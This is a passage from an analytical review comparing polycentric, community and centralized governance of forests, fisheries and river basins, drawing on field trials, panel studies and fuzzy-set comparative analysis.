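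Nepal's community forestry is closer to co-management than its name suggests. District forest offices approve each group's plan and can take a forest back from a group that violates its plan. The comparison of subdistricts measures the effect of the whole arrangement, so it can't show whether the forest offices helped or hindered, or by how much.

Since 1930, the government has turned over more and more state forest in the Indian Himalaya to village councils. *Decentralization for Cost-Effective Conservation* (Somanathan, Prabhakar and Mehta, 2009) compared council forests with nearby state forests, using historical and ecological information to separate the effect of management from other differences. The councils conserved their forests at least as well as the state did, and possibly better, at roughly a tenth of the cost per hectare. Few studies of shared resources report management costs,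 and council budgets can leave out villagers' unpaid work, so the real difference may be smaller.

Differences between countries can also be large. Brandt et al. (2017) studied unprotected forests in Bhutan, China, India, Myanmar and Nepal. Deforestation rates differed by up to 1.4 percent between countries, even after accounting for population density, access to markets and terrain. Rates were highest where forest policy aimed to maximize profit and land rights were unstable, and relatively low where policy emphasized conservation and community management. Five countries are too few to separate the effect of conservation policy from that of community management, and a central government that wants to keep its forests might do as well as a village with the same goal.

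### Randomized trials of monitoring

Random assignment deals with the keen-village problem because it gives keen and reluctant villages the same chance of receiving a program. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports on coordinated trials in six countries that tested monitoring by users, Ostrom's fourth principle. The researchers introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and collected data in 347 others for comparison. The trials in Liberia, Peru and Uganda concerned forests, and those in Brazil, China and Costa Rica concerned water.

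Across all six countries, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and made users more satisfied and better informed. Purohit's brief, also titled *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, reports that the effects were largest where overuse was worst. In every country except Brazil, at least 80 percent of communities kept monitoring in each quarter. In Brazil, partner organizations had a weaker local presence, and some communities couldn't use the equipment.

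Community forest monitoring had very different results in Peru and Uganda. In the Peruvian Amazon, most of the people who clear community forests are outsiders, though some have private deals with individual residents. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, worked with Indigenous federations and an environmental charity in 76 communities. The federations held a public lottery to choose 39 of them for the program. Each chosen community picked three monitors, who received monthly satellite-based deforestation alerts and were paid to check them on patrol. The community then decided whether to confront the intruders or call the authorities.

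In the first year, communities in the program lost an average of 8.4 hectares less forest than the others, a 52 percent reduction. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 19.4 hectares less to 2.6 hectares more, so the true effect could be zero. In the second year, the estimated reduction fell to 3.3 hectares and was even less certain. The first-year reduction was concentrated in the half of the communities at higher risk, where it averaged 22 hectares.

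The program also made residents less willing to take part in collective action on forests, the opposite of what the team predicted. Before the program, residents patrolled without pay, and many left the work to others. Now they saw patrolling as the job of the paid monitors, who Slough and colleagues say "function as bureaucrats." If the program did save trees, it may have done so by replacing voluntary cooperation with paid staff, and a state agency can also pay staff. But the communities still chose the monitors and decided what to do with their reports, which a state agency might not allow.

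Eisenbarth and colleagues studied 110 Ugandan villages where the villagers themselves cut the trees. The villages already met most of Ostrom's principles at least partly. Users' organizations had negotiated rules with the National Forest Authority, and the villages had graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes. But outsiders did most of the patrolling. The researchers trained six residents in each of 60 randomly chosen villages to survey forest paths every month for a year and present the results at village meetings.

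Overall forest use did not fall. In the areas that residents monitored, forest loss was half as common as in the comparison villages, saving about 450 square meters per village, though this result was uncertain. In nearby areas with little or no monitoring, each village in the program lost an estimated 12,600 square meters more than it otherwise would have. Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that some villagers moved their cutting elsewhere because they feared punishment.

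Ostrom's eighth principle, nested authority, is meant to address this problem. Uganda already had a National Forest Authority above the villages, but the cutting moved anyway. The principle may still be right, because an authority that exists on paper doesn't necessarily patrol the places where people go to avoid village monitors. The trial shows that strengthening one center in a polycentric system can make the whole system worse if the others don't adjust.

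### When local governments take over

Handing a forest to a local government is different from handing it to its users, because a mayor may answer to voters who would rather have farmland. Some scholars also warn, according to Andersson and Ostrom, that local governments will underinvest in conservation because much of the benefit, such as a stable climate, goes to people elsewhere.

Indonesia provides the strongest evidence for this worry. After the Suharto regime fell in 1998, the country gave many powers to its districts, many of which then split, so their number rose from fewer than 300 to more than 480 in a decade. District officials could let loggers take more than the law allowed. *The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics*, by Robin Burgess, Matthew Hansen, Benjamin Olken and colleagues (2012), tracks the results by satellite. Because provinces gained districts at different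 times, the paper compares changes in provinces that had just gained one with changes in provinces that hadn't. Each additional district raised a province's deforestation rate by about 8 percent and lowered local timber prices.

Their explanation is that districts compete to sell permission to log. Suppose the price of a truckload of timber is $100 minus $1 for every truckload sold, and cutting costs nothing. A single district that controlled all the forest would sell 50 truckloads at $50 each, because selling more would lower its income. Two competing districts would sell 67 truckloads between them at $33 each, and three would sell 75 at $25. Competing districts sell more because each ignores the income the others lose, as a farmer pumping from a shared aquifer ignores the water other farmers lose.

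Supporters of polycentric governance can't easily dismiss Indonesia's districts as merely fragmented. The districts had a real degree of independence, national forest law covered them all, and they adjusted to one another by competing. The weak point was the overarching rules, which officials often ignored.

In Bolivia, the results of decentralization depended on forest users. In 2007, Andersson and Ostrom proposed comparing forestry in three countries with different degrees of decentralization. Guatemala had given its municipalities broad powers, Bolivia had given them narrower ones, and Peru had given them none. *Decentralization Can Help Reduce Deforestation When User Groups Engage with Local Government* (Glenn Wright, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) made a version of this comparison by matching local government territories in Bolivia and Peru and following them over time. Forest cover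 was more stable in decentralized Bolivia, but only where forest user groups actively dealt with local officials. In those places, local governments also did more forestry work, cooperated more with their neighbors and had more capable staff.

This study comes closer to testing polycentric governance than the others, because it measures whether two kinds of authority took account of one another. Its result fits an earlier finding by Andersson, from 32 Bolivian municipalities, that users rated public forestry services higher where communities, municipalities and national bodies were better connected. But unlike the trials, it had no random assignment to protect it from bias. User groups may have dealt more with officials who were already competent, and Bolivia and Peru differ in much besides forest policy.

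Some direct evidence on overlap comes from one heavily deforested province, where national parks and national forests kept more of their trees between 2000 and 2019 in areas that were also community-managed forests. The villages may have chosen patches that were easier to protect, although the comparison used matching to reduce this problem.

The table sorts the main comparisons by the form of governance they test and lists the nearest thing to a shock in each.

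| Evidence | What researchers compared | What it tests | Nearest thing to a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 user groups in several countries | Groups that monitored more or less regularly | Monitoring by users | None |
| Nepal | Subdistricts with and without community forests | Co-management | Civil war until 2006, within a single 12-year comparison |
| Indian Himalaya | Village-council and state forests | Community management against state control | None |
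| Peru trial | Communities with and without paid monitors | Monitoring by users, with outside support | Continuing invasion by outsiders |
| Uganda trial | Villages with and without resident monitors | Monitoring by users, within co-management | None |
| Indonesia | Provinces as they gained districts | Decentralization to competing local governments | Changes in oil and gas revenue |
| Bolivia and Peru | Decentralized and centralized territories | Decentralization, and partly polycentric governance | None |

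None of these comparisons measured how different regimes recovered from the same fire, drought or price crash. The evidence from Indonesia comes closest. Officials there allowed less illegal logging when their district earned more from oil and gas, but the effect faded as new officials took over. The other evidence covers how fast forests shrank or grew under ordinary pressure, which is only a proxy for resilience.

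### Who gained and who lost access

The figure of 14 households per area in Nepal is a net change. It could mean that 14 households escaped poverty and none became poor, or that 30 escaped and 16 became poor. When a village closes a hillside so that young trees can grow, it usually hurts families with no trees of their own the most, because they must find firewood and fodder elsewhere. Oldekop and colleagues found that poverty fell on average, so these losses did not outweigh the gains overall, but the average doesn't show who bore them.

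In *Poverty, Property Rights and Collective Action* (2005), Bhim Adhikari surveyed 330 households in eight Nepali forest user groups and found that richer households earned more from the community forest than poorer ones. Land and livestock explain much of this difference, because a family needs animals to profit from fodder and fields to profit from leaf litter. Equal rights to collect these products therefore produce unequal incomes, even where local elites don't control the committees.

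Formal recognition can also shut people out. A government that hands over a forest has to decide who belongs to the user group, and herders who pass through once a year may be left out. This could help explain why Hajjar and colleagues often found that rights got worse under policies meant to strengthen them. In Peru, by contrast, the program didn't take away anyone's legal access, because clearing by outsiders was already illegal. The people most likely to lose income were residents with secret deals, and some of the patrol money went to other residents.

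### Carbon payments and the pull of the center

Since the late 2000s, governments and companies in richer countries have paid for forests to store carbon, often under a United Nations framework called REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation). In *Does REDD+ Threaten to Recentralize Forest Governance?* (2010), Jacob Phelps, Edward Webb and Agrawal argued that this money could reverse decades of decentralization. Buyers pay for measured results, so they want national baselines and reliable monitoring, which ministries are better equipped to provide than villages. The foreign income also gives ministries a reason to keep degraded hillsides they were once willing to give away.

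The incentives are real, but payments don't have to go through a ministry. *Cash for Carbon* (Jayachandran et al., 2017) reported a trial in 121 Ugandan villages in which a local organization paid forest owners not to cut trees. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2 percent in the villages where owners could sign up and by 9.1 percent in the others. The payments went to individual owners of private forest, so the trial doesn't show how to pay a community for a shared forest. A pilot in three Nepali watersheds paid about a hundred community forest user groups, and based more than half of each payment on social criteria, such as the number of poor households, instead of on carbon.

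Displacement is the best argument for some central role. A buyer who looked only at the monitored areas in the Ugandan monitoring trial would have paid each village for saving 450 square meters of forest, while the surrounding area lost 28 times as much. Some organization has to measure the larger area, but it doesn't also have to decide who may collect firewood. Peru's program divided the work roughly this way, with a national platform producing the deforestation alerts and the communities deciding how to respond. Phelps and colleagues described the risk that a ministry with the data and the money will want to make the rules as well.

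Central control can also return for other reasons. In 2014 Indonesia moved most authority over forests from its districts to its provinces, which reduced the number of competing local governments but moved decisions further from the villages. In February 2019 an Indian Supreme Court ruling threatened two million Indigenous households with eviction from land set aside for conservation, but the court suspended its order before the end of the month. *Reductions in deforestation and poverty from decentralized forest management in Nepal*, a blog post about the study of the same name, uses the ruling as an example of how conservation can disregard the people who live on the land.

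## Fisheries: co-management, quotas and catch shares

Nobody can count the fish in the sea directly, as satellites can count clearings in a forest, and fish cross the boundaries that governments draw. Researchers have usually compared quotas under a limit set by the state with co-management by fishers and the state. Because many fisheries use both at once, most of this research tests a narrower question than whether polycentric governance works better than centralized governance.

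### Four ways to limit a catch

The simplest limit is a total allowable catch. Scientists estimate the stock, a state agency sets the total, and the season closes when the boats have landed that much. This can protect the fish, but it gives fishers a reason to hurry. Suppose ten boats fish under a limit of 1,000 tons and each can land 5 tons a day. The season lasts 20 days, and each boat lands 100 tons. If one owner doubles her boat's daily catch, the season shrinks to about 18 days, and she lands 182 tons while the others land 91 each. The others then have to buy bigger boats too. Once they all have, the season lasts 10 days and each boat lands 100 tons again, but every owner has a larger boat to pay for.

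Catch shares remove the reason to race for fish. Each holder has a secure right to a fixed percentage of the total allowed catch, say 10 percent, and can take it whenever fishing pays best. A bigger boat would let a holder finish sooner but not land more. If the agency cuts the total from 1,000 tons to 800, a 10 percent share falls from 100 tons to 80 without a new argument about who should give up what. Many systems also let holders sell or lease their shares.

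Supporters of catch shares expect holders to look after the stock, because a share is worth more when fish are plentiful. But like Hardin's herder, a holder can still gain by secretly taking more than her share, so somebody has to count landings and punish cheats.

Territorial rights limit who may fish in an area. An association of fishers might have exclusive use of a bay and make most of the rules inside it. Co-management is defined by who makes the decisions, so it can use any of these tools. Some co-management committees make binding rules, while others only advise an official who can ignore them.

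| Regime | What it limits | What fishers decide | What it needs from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total allowable catch alone | The amount the whole fleet lands | How hard to fish until the season closes | A stock estimate and the power to close the season |
| Catch shares | The fleet's total and each holder's part of it | When to fish, and often whether to sell or lease | The same estimate, plus a check on each holder's landings |
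| Territorial rights | Who may fish in an area | Often most rules inside the area | Help in keeping outsiders away |
| Co-management | Whatever the fishers and the state agree to limit | Anything from advice to binding rules | Recognition of the committee and usually enforcement |

### What catch shares have achieved

There is good evidence that catch shares slow the race to fish. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, matched each of 39 US fisheries that adopted them with a similar fishery that didn't, then compared both before and after the change. Birkenbach reports in *Research highlight* that boats with catch shares took about a month longer on average to land 80 percent of the year's catch, which gives them more freedom to avoid storms and sell when prices are better. The season became shorter in a handful of cases, which tended to involve cheaper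 species in fisheries with several species, perhaps because boats caught the cheap fish quickly to leave time for the valuable ones.

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, looked for an effect on fish stocks, which can't be inferred from a longer season. They used records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted tradable quotas or a variation on them. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below a tenth of its highest recorded catch. By that definition, about 27 percent of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, and the rate among quota fisheries was about half the rate among the others.

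Governments hadn't chosen these 121 fisheries at random, and many were in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. So Costello and his co-authors compared them with other fisheries in similar ecosystems or of the same species, and found that the quota fisheries were about 7 percentage points less likely to have collapsed. Each further year under quotas lowered the risk by about half a percentage point, roughly canceling the upward trend in fisheries without them. They calculated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9 percent would have been in collapse by 2003.

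Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, doubted that this showed causation. In their own data, covering more than 50 years and about 800 species, fisheries with and without quotas had already followed different paths before quotas began. Quota fisheries were mostly in richer, more democratic countries with stronger legal protection of property. A government might also introduce quotas because a fishery is thriving and there are profits to divide, which would exaggerate the benefit of quotas, or because it is failing and fishers will accept drastic change, which would hide the benefit.

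To deal with this, Isaksen and Richter controlled for national income, trade and other changing conditions. They also used a country's adoption of quota systems for forests, water, hunting or pollution to predict whether it would adopt them for fish, on the assumption that those systems reflect a general preference for quotas and not the state of the fish. This method fails if countries with that preference also protect fish better in other ways, which is hard to rule out.

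Isaksen and Richter still found a benefit, estimating that quotas lowered the probability of collapse by 7 to 8 percent on average. The effect appeared only about a decade after a quota system began, so a five-year study would have found almost nothing, and it grew to 21 percent after 26 years. For the small group of stocks whose size scientists had estimated directly, the pattern was similar but too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

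Catches can shrink for reasons other than a shortage of fish. Demand may fall, or an agency may close a fishery to save it, which would look like a collapse in catch records. Studies that used estimates of the stock itself found less effect from quotas, according to Isaksen and Richter's review. Chu examined 20 stocks and found that quotas helped some, harmed others and had no clear effect on the rest. Essington found that in 15 North American fisheries, quotas left average stock size and landings unchanged but made landings and the fraction of fish caught each year less variable. In Holling's terms, that is evidence of stability, but it doesn't show how large a shock those stocks could absorb.

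*Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries* (Melnychuk, Kurota and colleagues, 2021) tracks 288 stocks, which supplied about 30 percent of the world's marine catch, through the introduction of nine kinds of management measure. Individual quotas had no significant effect by themselves. Rebuilding plans, which close a depleted fishery or cut its catch deeply, had the strongest effect. When governments combined these plans with the other measures, fishing pressure fell by more than half in the first year. Rules that state in advance how the catch limit should fall as a stock shrinks also helped a little. These rules add to a regime's adaptive capacity because managers don't have to negotiate the size of the cut while the stock is declining.

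The effects added up as stock-level, national and international measures were combined. This supports having several levels of authority, but Melnychuk and colleagues didn't measure whether the fishers had any say. Their sample also leaves out most fisheries in South and Southeast Asia. *More management measures lead to healthier fish populations* (2021) notes that India, Indonesia and China alone account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's catch, and that scientists have assessed almost none of it. Central limits have therefore been tested mainly in places with unusually capable governments.

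### Who ends up with the quota

When holders can sell their shares, a few owners usually buy up many of them. Isaksen and Richter mention that a smaller group may find it easier to cooperate. But fishers who lease their quota from absentee owners have less reason to protect the stock than the theory assumes.

New England's groundfish fleet, which catches cod and other bottom-dwelling fish, became more concentrated after it switched to catch shares in 2010. Birkenbach contrasts it with the Pacific groundfish program, which has rules to limit concentration. TerraDaily's *New Study Offers Solution To Global Fisheries Collapse* (2008), a reprinted university press release, reports that ownership caps and community-owned quotas have kept some ports lively.

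Concentration can also make fishing households less resilient. In Shelburne County, Nova Scotia, the number of groundfish vessels fell from 633 in 1996 to 156 in 2005, after individual quotas had spread to every type of vessel. The collapse of cod and government cuts to catch limits also contributed. When lobster prices later fell, fishers who tried to return to groundfish had to pay high prices to lease quota. In the 1970s, their parents could switch between cod, halibut, herring, mackerel and lobster as conditions changed.

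Formal fishing rights can disturb a community even if nobody sells them. Carlisle found that in Ngarchelong, a rural state of Palau, custom determines who may fish, and residents apply it flexibly. They let people who have moved away keep their fishing rights, and those people send material support in return. A register of licensed fishers could end that exchange without reducing residents' catch.

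### What studies of co-management can show

In *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (2011), Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo scored 130 co-managed fisheries on eight outcomes. According to a University of Washington release, 40 percent did well on at least six outcomes, 25 percent on four or five, and the rest on three or fewer. Success was most closely associated with community leaders, strong social cohesion, individual or community quotas, and community-run protected areas.

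Every fishery in the sample was co-managed, so these figures can't show whether co-management does better than central control. Successful fisheries may also have been more likely to be included. The study is more useful for explaining why some co-managed fisheries do better than others, though observers who know that a fishery recovered may be more likely to judge that it had a good leader.

Later research has been more cautious. Cinner and colleagues (2012) write that co-management can sustain fish and improve livelihoods, but can also create new incentives to overfish and worsen existing inequalities. *The importance of interplay between leadership and social capital in shaping outcomes* (2017) compares six areas with territorial rights in Chile and finds that earlier research had concentrated on the fish and largely neglected the social consequences. The comparison can suggest how leadership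 and trust matter, but six areas are too few to separate their effects from those of other differences between the areas.

### Lobster in Maine and Nova Scotia

The fishery comparison that best fits the debate is between two lobster fisheries on the same coast of North America. *Weak feedbacks, governance mismatches, and the robustness of social-ecological systems* (Barnett and Anderies, 2014) re-examines Port Lameron, a pseudonym for three communities in southwest Nova Scotia, and compares it with Maine, where the government recognized fishers' self-government. In 1990, Ostrom had called Port Lameron's self-government fragile because it lacked that recognition.

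In the 1970s, fishers in both places claimed the waters near their home port, shunned or slandered rule-breakers, and sometimes destroyed their gear. In 1977 the Canadian government took control of the sea out to 200 miles and treated these customary territories as open to all. When officials began to enforce a trap limit in the 1980s, about 100 fishers burned and sank two patrol boats. The government responded by setting up groups of lobster fishers. These grew into today's boards and committees, but the federal minister still makes the decisions.

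The United States also claimed federal control in 1977, but Maine's fishers and state officials lobbied to get some of it back. Laws passed in 1993 and 1995 gave the Atlantic states more authority and divided Maine's waters into zones, each with an elected council. License holders in each zone voted on how many traps a boat could use, and every zone chose a limit between 600 and 800. Maine comes fairly close to polycentric governance, since federal, state and local bodies all make rules and respond to one another. Nova Scotia is closer to a centralized regime with advisory committees.

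Barnett and Anderies argue that Maine's fishers can revise their rules to fit local problems, while Nova Scotia's mostly can't. Of the 113 people they surveyed in the Canadian fishery, 61 percent seldom or never went to their associations' meetings. Many said they had no say or that nothing ever changed. The old understanding that people should set their traps well apart had weakened. Licenses had also become speculative investments. One had cost Can$250 soon after the government limited entry, and after 1999 the price in one area rose above Can$500,000. Maine avoided this speculation by giving licenses to people on a waiting list.

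However, lobster landings have grown under both regimes since 1975, 3.6-fold in Canada and 4.8-fold in the United States. One explanation, unrelated to either regime, is the loss of cod, which used to eat lobsters. Fleets had removed most of the cod by the end of the 1980s, leaving lobsters almost without predators on both sides of the border.

Wilson (2013) points out that the Maine communities that conserved lobster also wiped out their local groundfish and sea urchins, which is another difficulty for anyone who credits the state's institutions. Their habits of self-government were presumably the same for each species, so something about lobster fishing probably made cooperation easier. For instance, fishers can return an undersized or egg-bearing lobster to the sea alive, which makes rules about size and breeding females easy to follow.

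The two fisheries differed more in income. By 2011, Maine's fishers had maintained or increased their earnings, while 54 percent of those surveyed around Port Lameron in 2012 said their income had fallen since 2006. Part of the difference comes from the fishing season, which opens in November around Port Lameron. About half of Canada's catch comes in within 15 days, which floods the market. Barnett and Anderies attribute the hardship to gluts, low prices, expensive licenses and dependence on lobster, and they blame the weak link between fishers and government for the failure to do much about it.

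In 2012, a local board in Nova Scotia let lobster license holders vote on cutting the autumn trap limit from 375 to 300 to reduce the glut, and 60.6 percent voted no. Barnett and Anderies interpret the result as a sign of distrust built up over decades, since many fishers believed that officials would be slow to undo a rule that failed. But the voters may simply have thought the cut would cost them more than it earned. Wiber (2017) suggests that coordination in this region's lobster fishery may be hard mainly because people hold values that are difficult to reconcile.

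Lobster prices fell in both countries after 2008, so the two regimes faced roughly the same shock, which is rare in this literature. In *Understanding Social Resilience in the Maine Lobster Industry*, Henry and Johnson (2015) studied Maine's response to the first fall, a brief recovery in 2010 and 2011, and a second collapse in 2012. They found that the industry was not responding effectively. Maine's fishers had more power to change their rules, but that power had not yet helped them find a good response to falling prices.

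Barnett and Anderies claim only that Maine's fishery has more potential to adapt than Nova Scotia's. They did their fieldwork in Nova Scotia but relied on other people's research for Maine, and they recommend more polycentric governance for both fisheries. In Maine, boat captains had used anonymous postal votes to tighten their control over licenses, while crew members had no vote. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that fishers take part more readily when their votes count, but weak evidence that the resulting regime is more resilient.

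### Why quotas against co-management is a poor test

Comparing Costello's 121 fisheries with Gutiérrez's 130 is a poor way to judge whether central or shared control works better, because the two samples don't represent opposite approaches. Costello and colleagues counted shares held by communities and cooperatives as catch shares, and Gutiérrez and colleagues found that quotas were among the best predictors of success in co-managed fisheries. A cooperative that manages its own quota could count as a success for both catch shares and co-management.

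Both approaches also depend on the state in similar ways. With catch shares, someone has to set the total catch and stop people without shares from fishing. A co-management committee can persuade its members to use fewer traps, but that achieves little if a trawler from elsewhere can take what they leave. Barnett and Anderies acknowledge that Canada's government helped coastal communities by limiting foreign trawlers, even while it ignored their customs.

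A better test would compare fisheries that have the same total catch limit and equally good enforcement but differ in whether independent local bodies or the state agency set the remaining rules. Costello, Gutiérrez and their colleagues didn't make this comparison, so their results can't settle premise 3.

### When the fish move

Many stocks are shifting as the sea warms, which is a problem for every regime that depends on a boundary. Customary territories in Maine and Nova Scotia used to be fairly flexible because neighboring ports renegotiated them as conditions changed, but formal lines are more rigid. In 1968 Canada drew a line between two lobster areas beside Port Lameron, cutting the port's fishers off from some of their ancestral grounds. They later lobbied to move it, but it had not moved when Barnett and Anderies wrote. Maine's zones, which are larger than the old territories, caused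 similar disputes between ports that had once shared grounds. Recognizing local rights can therefore reduce the flexibility that made them useful.

Catch shares adjust automatically to the size of a stock but not to its location. Suppose scientists recommend a catch of 100,000 tons from a stock that two countries split 80 to 20, based on past catches. The fish then shift until half of them are in the second country's waters. If the first country keeps taking 80,000 tons and the second claims 50,000, together they exceed the recommended catch by 30 percent. This can happen even if both countries run excellent quota systems at home and every boat obeys its limit.

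This has happened with mackerel in the northeast Atlantic. In the late 2000s the fish spread into Icelandic waters, and Iceland began to set its own catch limit. Since then, the governments' combined limits have repeatedly exceeded what scientists advised. In September 2025, the international council that advises them recommended a cut of about 70 percent for 2026. These governments are independent and respond to one another, but they have lacked a shared rule that could settle their dispute over shares, so by definition the regime is closer to fragmented than polycentric.

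Individual quotas are less common for highly migratory fish, which are among the hardest to govern, because a quota for fish that cross borders often requires an agreement between governments. In Isaksen and Richter's data for 2005, highly migratory species made up 10 percent of the fisheries with quota systems and 26 percent of the rest. Melnychuk and colleagues found that stocks did better after countries ratified United Nations fishing agreements, which suggests that common rules above the national level help. But neither team compared how quickly different regimes adjusted when stocks moved across a border. Countries could agree in advance on a formula that shifts their shares as surveys find the fish in new places, much as some already have rules for reducing the catch when a stock shrinks, but the country losing the fish would have to accept the formula before it knew how much it would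 lose.

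## River basins: direct comparisons of polycentric and centralized regimes

A direct test of premise 3 would compare polycentric regimes with centralized ones. Researchers have come closest to this with river basins, the areas of land that drain into a single river. Most basins cross several towns or provinces, and whatever an upstream city takes or pollutes affects everyone downstream, so governments have tried many ways of dividing authority over them. Only a few studies compare these arrangements by type, and several come from one group of researchers around Claudia Pahl-Wostl at the University of Osnabrück in Germany.

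### Twenty-nine basins and four kinds of regime

From 2009 to 2011 the European Commission funded Twin2Go, a project that collected comparable case studies of 29 basins in rich, emerging and developing countries. *From applying panaceas to mastering complexity* (Pahl-Wostl, Lebel and colleagues, 2012) used these studies to examine how a basin's governance relates to its performance, taking account of its environment and economy. Regimes that distributed power but coordinated it effectively performed better in diverse contexts and responded better to climate change. Legal frameworks had a weaker influence, which varied more from place to place.

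Some rivers were in fairly good condition even though their countries had poor governance. The 2012 study took this as a reason to build good governance before economic growth damages such rivers. This is reasonable because a river with few factories and pumps can stay clean whoever governs it. But it also means that governance scores alone can't show whether a river is healthy.

In 2014 Pahl-Wostl and Knieper extended the analysis, using 27 basins. They classified regimes by how widely power was distributed and how well the authorities coordinated.

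| | Good coordination | Poor coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Power distributed | Polycentric | Fragmented |
| Power concentrated | Centralized and coordinated | Centralized and rent-seeking (officials use their positions for private gain) |

Because the grid separates good coordination from bad on both sides, it doesn't remove badly run regimes from the polycentric group alone.

According to Pahl-Wostl, Basurto and Villamayor-Tomas in *Comparative case study analysis*, regional experts provided the data for the 2014 study by filling in a questionnaire with 81 indicators. The researchers condensed the answers into four scores for each basin: distribution of power, coordination between levels of government, coordination between sectors such as farming and energy, and adaptive capacity, here meaning the capacity to adapt to climate change.

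### How fsQCA works

The 2014 study used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA), which scores how fully each case belongs to various sets and looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. In the set of basins with distributed power, a score of 1 means a basin fully belongs, 0 means it is fully outside, and 0.5 means its membership is as ambiguous as possible. Researchers choose which raw answers correspond to these scores, a step called calibration.

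A basin's membership in a combination of conditions is its lowest score on any of those conditions. A basin that scores 0.9 for distributed power and 0.4 for coordination has a membership of 0.4 in "distributed and coordinated." Researchers score the absence of a condition by subtracting the condition's score from 1, so this basin's membership in "poorly coordinated" is 0.6.

A combination counts as sufficient for an outcome if basins belong to the outcome at least as strongly as they belong to the combination. Two formulas measure how nearly this is true and how much of the outcome the combination accounts for. In both, x is a basin's membership in the combination, y is its membership in the outcome, and min(x, y) is the smaller of the two:

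Consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ x

Coverage = Σ min(x, y) / Σ y

Suppose researchers want to know whether distributed and coordinated power is sufficient for high adaptive capacity, and have four basins.

| Basin | Distributed and coordinated (x) | High adaptive capacity (y) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
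| Total | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Consistency is 1.9 / 2.0, or 0.95, and falls short of 1 only because basin A's membership in the outcome is slightly lower than its membership in the combination. Coverage is 1.9 / 2.5, or 0.76, so the combination leaves about a quarter of the adaptive capacity in these basins unexplained. Half of the unexplained part is in basin C, which adapts fairly well without much distributed and coordinated power.

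The method suits this subject because several combinations of conditions can pass the test for the same outcome, so polycentric and centralized regimes could both turn out to be good ways to run a river. Researchers usually require a consistency of at least 0.75 to 0.80, but even unrelated scores can reach that level when they lie near the middle. Suppose four basins have coordination and adaptive capacity scores of (0.7, 0.7), (0.7, 0.3), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.3). The two scores are unrelated, yet coordination has a consistency of 0.80 with both high and low adaptive capacity. Researchers therefore need to check both outcomes.

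Pahl-Wostl and Knieper found that features of polycentric regimes best explained high adaptive capacity, while features of both fragmented and centralized regimes appeared on the paths to low adaptive capacity. Whether formal institutions were effective also mattered, particularly on those paths.

This is the most direct support for premise 3 so far, and it also suggests that many authorities without coordination are no better than one. However, the summary by Pahl-Wostl and colleagues links low adaptive capacity to centralized regimes without separating coordinated ones from rent-seeking ones, and a supporter of central control would recommend only the coordinated kind. The evidence is weaker for premise 2, that scholars measured resilience, because the experts judged how well a regime could adapt and nobody measured how fast the basins recovered from the same drought.

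### Could the experts have built in the result?

The same questionnaire supplied the scores for the regime and for its adaptive capacity. An expert who thinks highly of a basin's managers may rate them generously on everything, which could make the two scores look related when they aren't. Suppose that each expert on the four unrelated basins moves both scores halfway toward their average. The basin with 0.7 and 0.3 then gets 0.6 and 0.4, and the basin with 0.3 and 0.7 gets 0.4 and 0.6. The other two stay the same. Consistency rises from 0.80 to 0.90, although nothing about the basins has changed.

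Researchers can also build their own idea of a good regime into the questions they write. Huntjens, Pahl-Wostl and Grin (2010) did this openly in *Climate change adaptation in European river basins*, an earlier comparison of four areas in Hungary, Ukraine, Portugal and the Netherlands. They described what an adaptive and integrated regime should look like, then turned the description into 33 variables with 62 indicators, so a regime could score well by resembling what they already recommended.

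To reduce this problem, Huntjens and colleagues judged the outcome with a separate list of physical measures against floods and droughts, drawn from European and Dutch government reports. Experts said whether each measure was in place, planned, or necessary but not yet planned. An expert is less likely to misjudge whether a dike exists than whether a regime is adaptive. But experts still answered both questionnaires, and the team acknowledged that the list couldn't show whether the measures worked.

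Expert bias could explain the 2014 result only if the experts favored coordination as well as local control, because fragmented regimes also distribute power and they did badly. That is quite possible, since few people approve of agencies that don't coordinate. Donors had also promoted decentralization and integrated water management for years, so experts may have expected the combination to work. A better test would have one group classify the regimes and another, who didn't know the classification, compare reservoir levels or flood damage.

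Huntjens and colleagues found that bottom-up governance was not a straightforward solution for large river basins with many competing uses, and that all four regimes were still looking for a balance between local and central control. They also found that people tended to neglect the kind of extreme they faced less often, which was floods in the Alentejo region of Portugal and droughts in Rivierenland in the Netherlands. A follow-up study of eight regimes in Europe, Africa and Asia, which Pahl-Wostl summarized in a set of slides, also pointed to a balance between bottom-up and top-down processes. It found that cooperation and good information management were the key factors behind policy learning.

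The policy advice was firmer than the research. adelphi (2011), a German consultancy, reported that the Twin2Go comparison favored polycentric regimes and therefore advised governments and donors to promote reforms that distribute and coordinate authority. The 2012 study described its analyses as exploratory. adelphi did recommend gradual reform, because practices brought in from another basin might take many years to mature.

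### Forty-one cases from published research

*Successful water governance pathways across problem contexts* (Bilalova, Jager and colleagues, 2025) also used fsQCA but started from published case studies. It covers 41 cases, 20 of groundwater depletion by farming and 21 of pollution in rivers, lakes and other surface water. A case counted as a success if the original study reported that governance had improved the problem. The article gives 18 successes in its methods section but 17 in its results, and the scores in its appendix also add up to 17.

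This makes the outcome depend less on one expert's general impression, but it still depends on human judgment. The published studies left gaps in 31 of the cases, which Bilalova and colleagues filled with expert surveys and further reading. Two people tested the coding and mostly agreed, and one of them then coded the rest.

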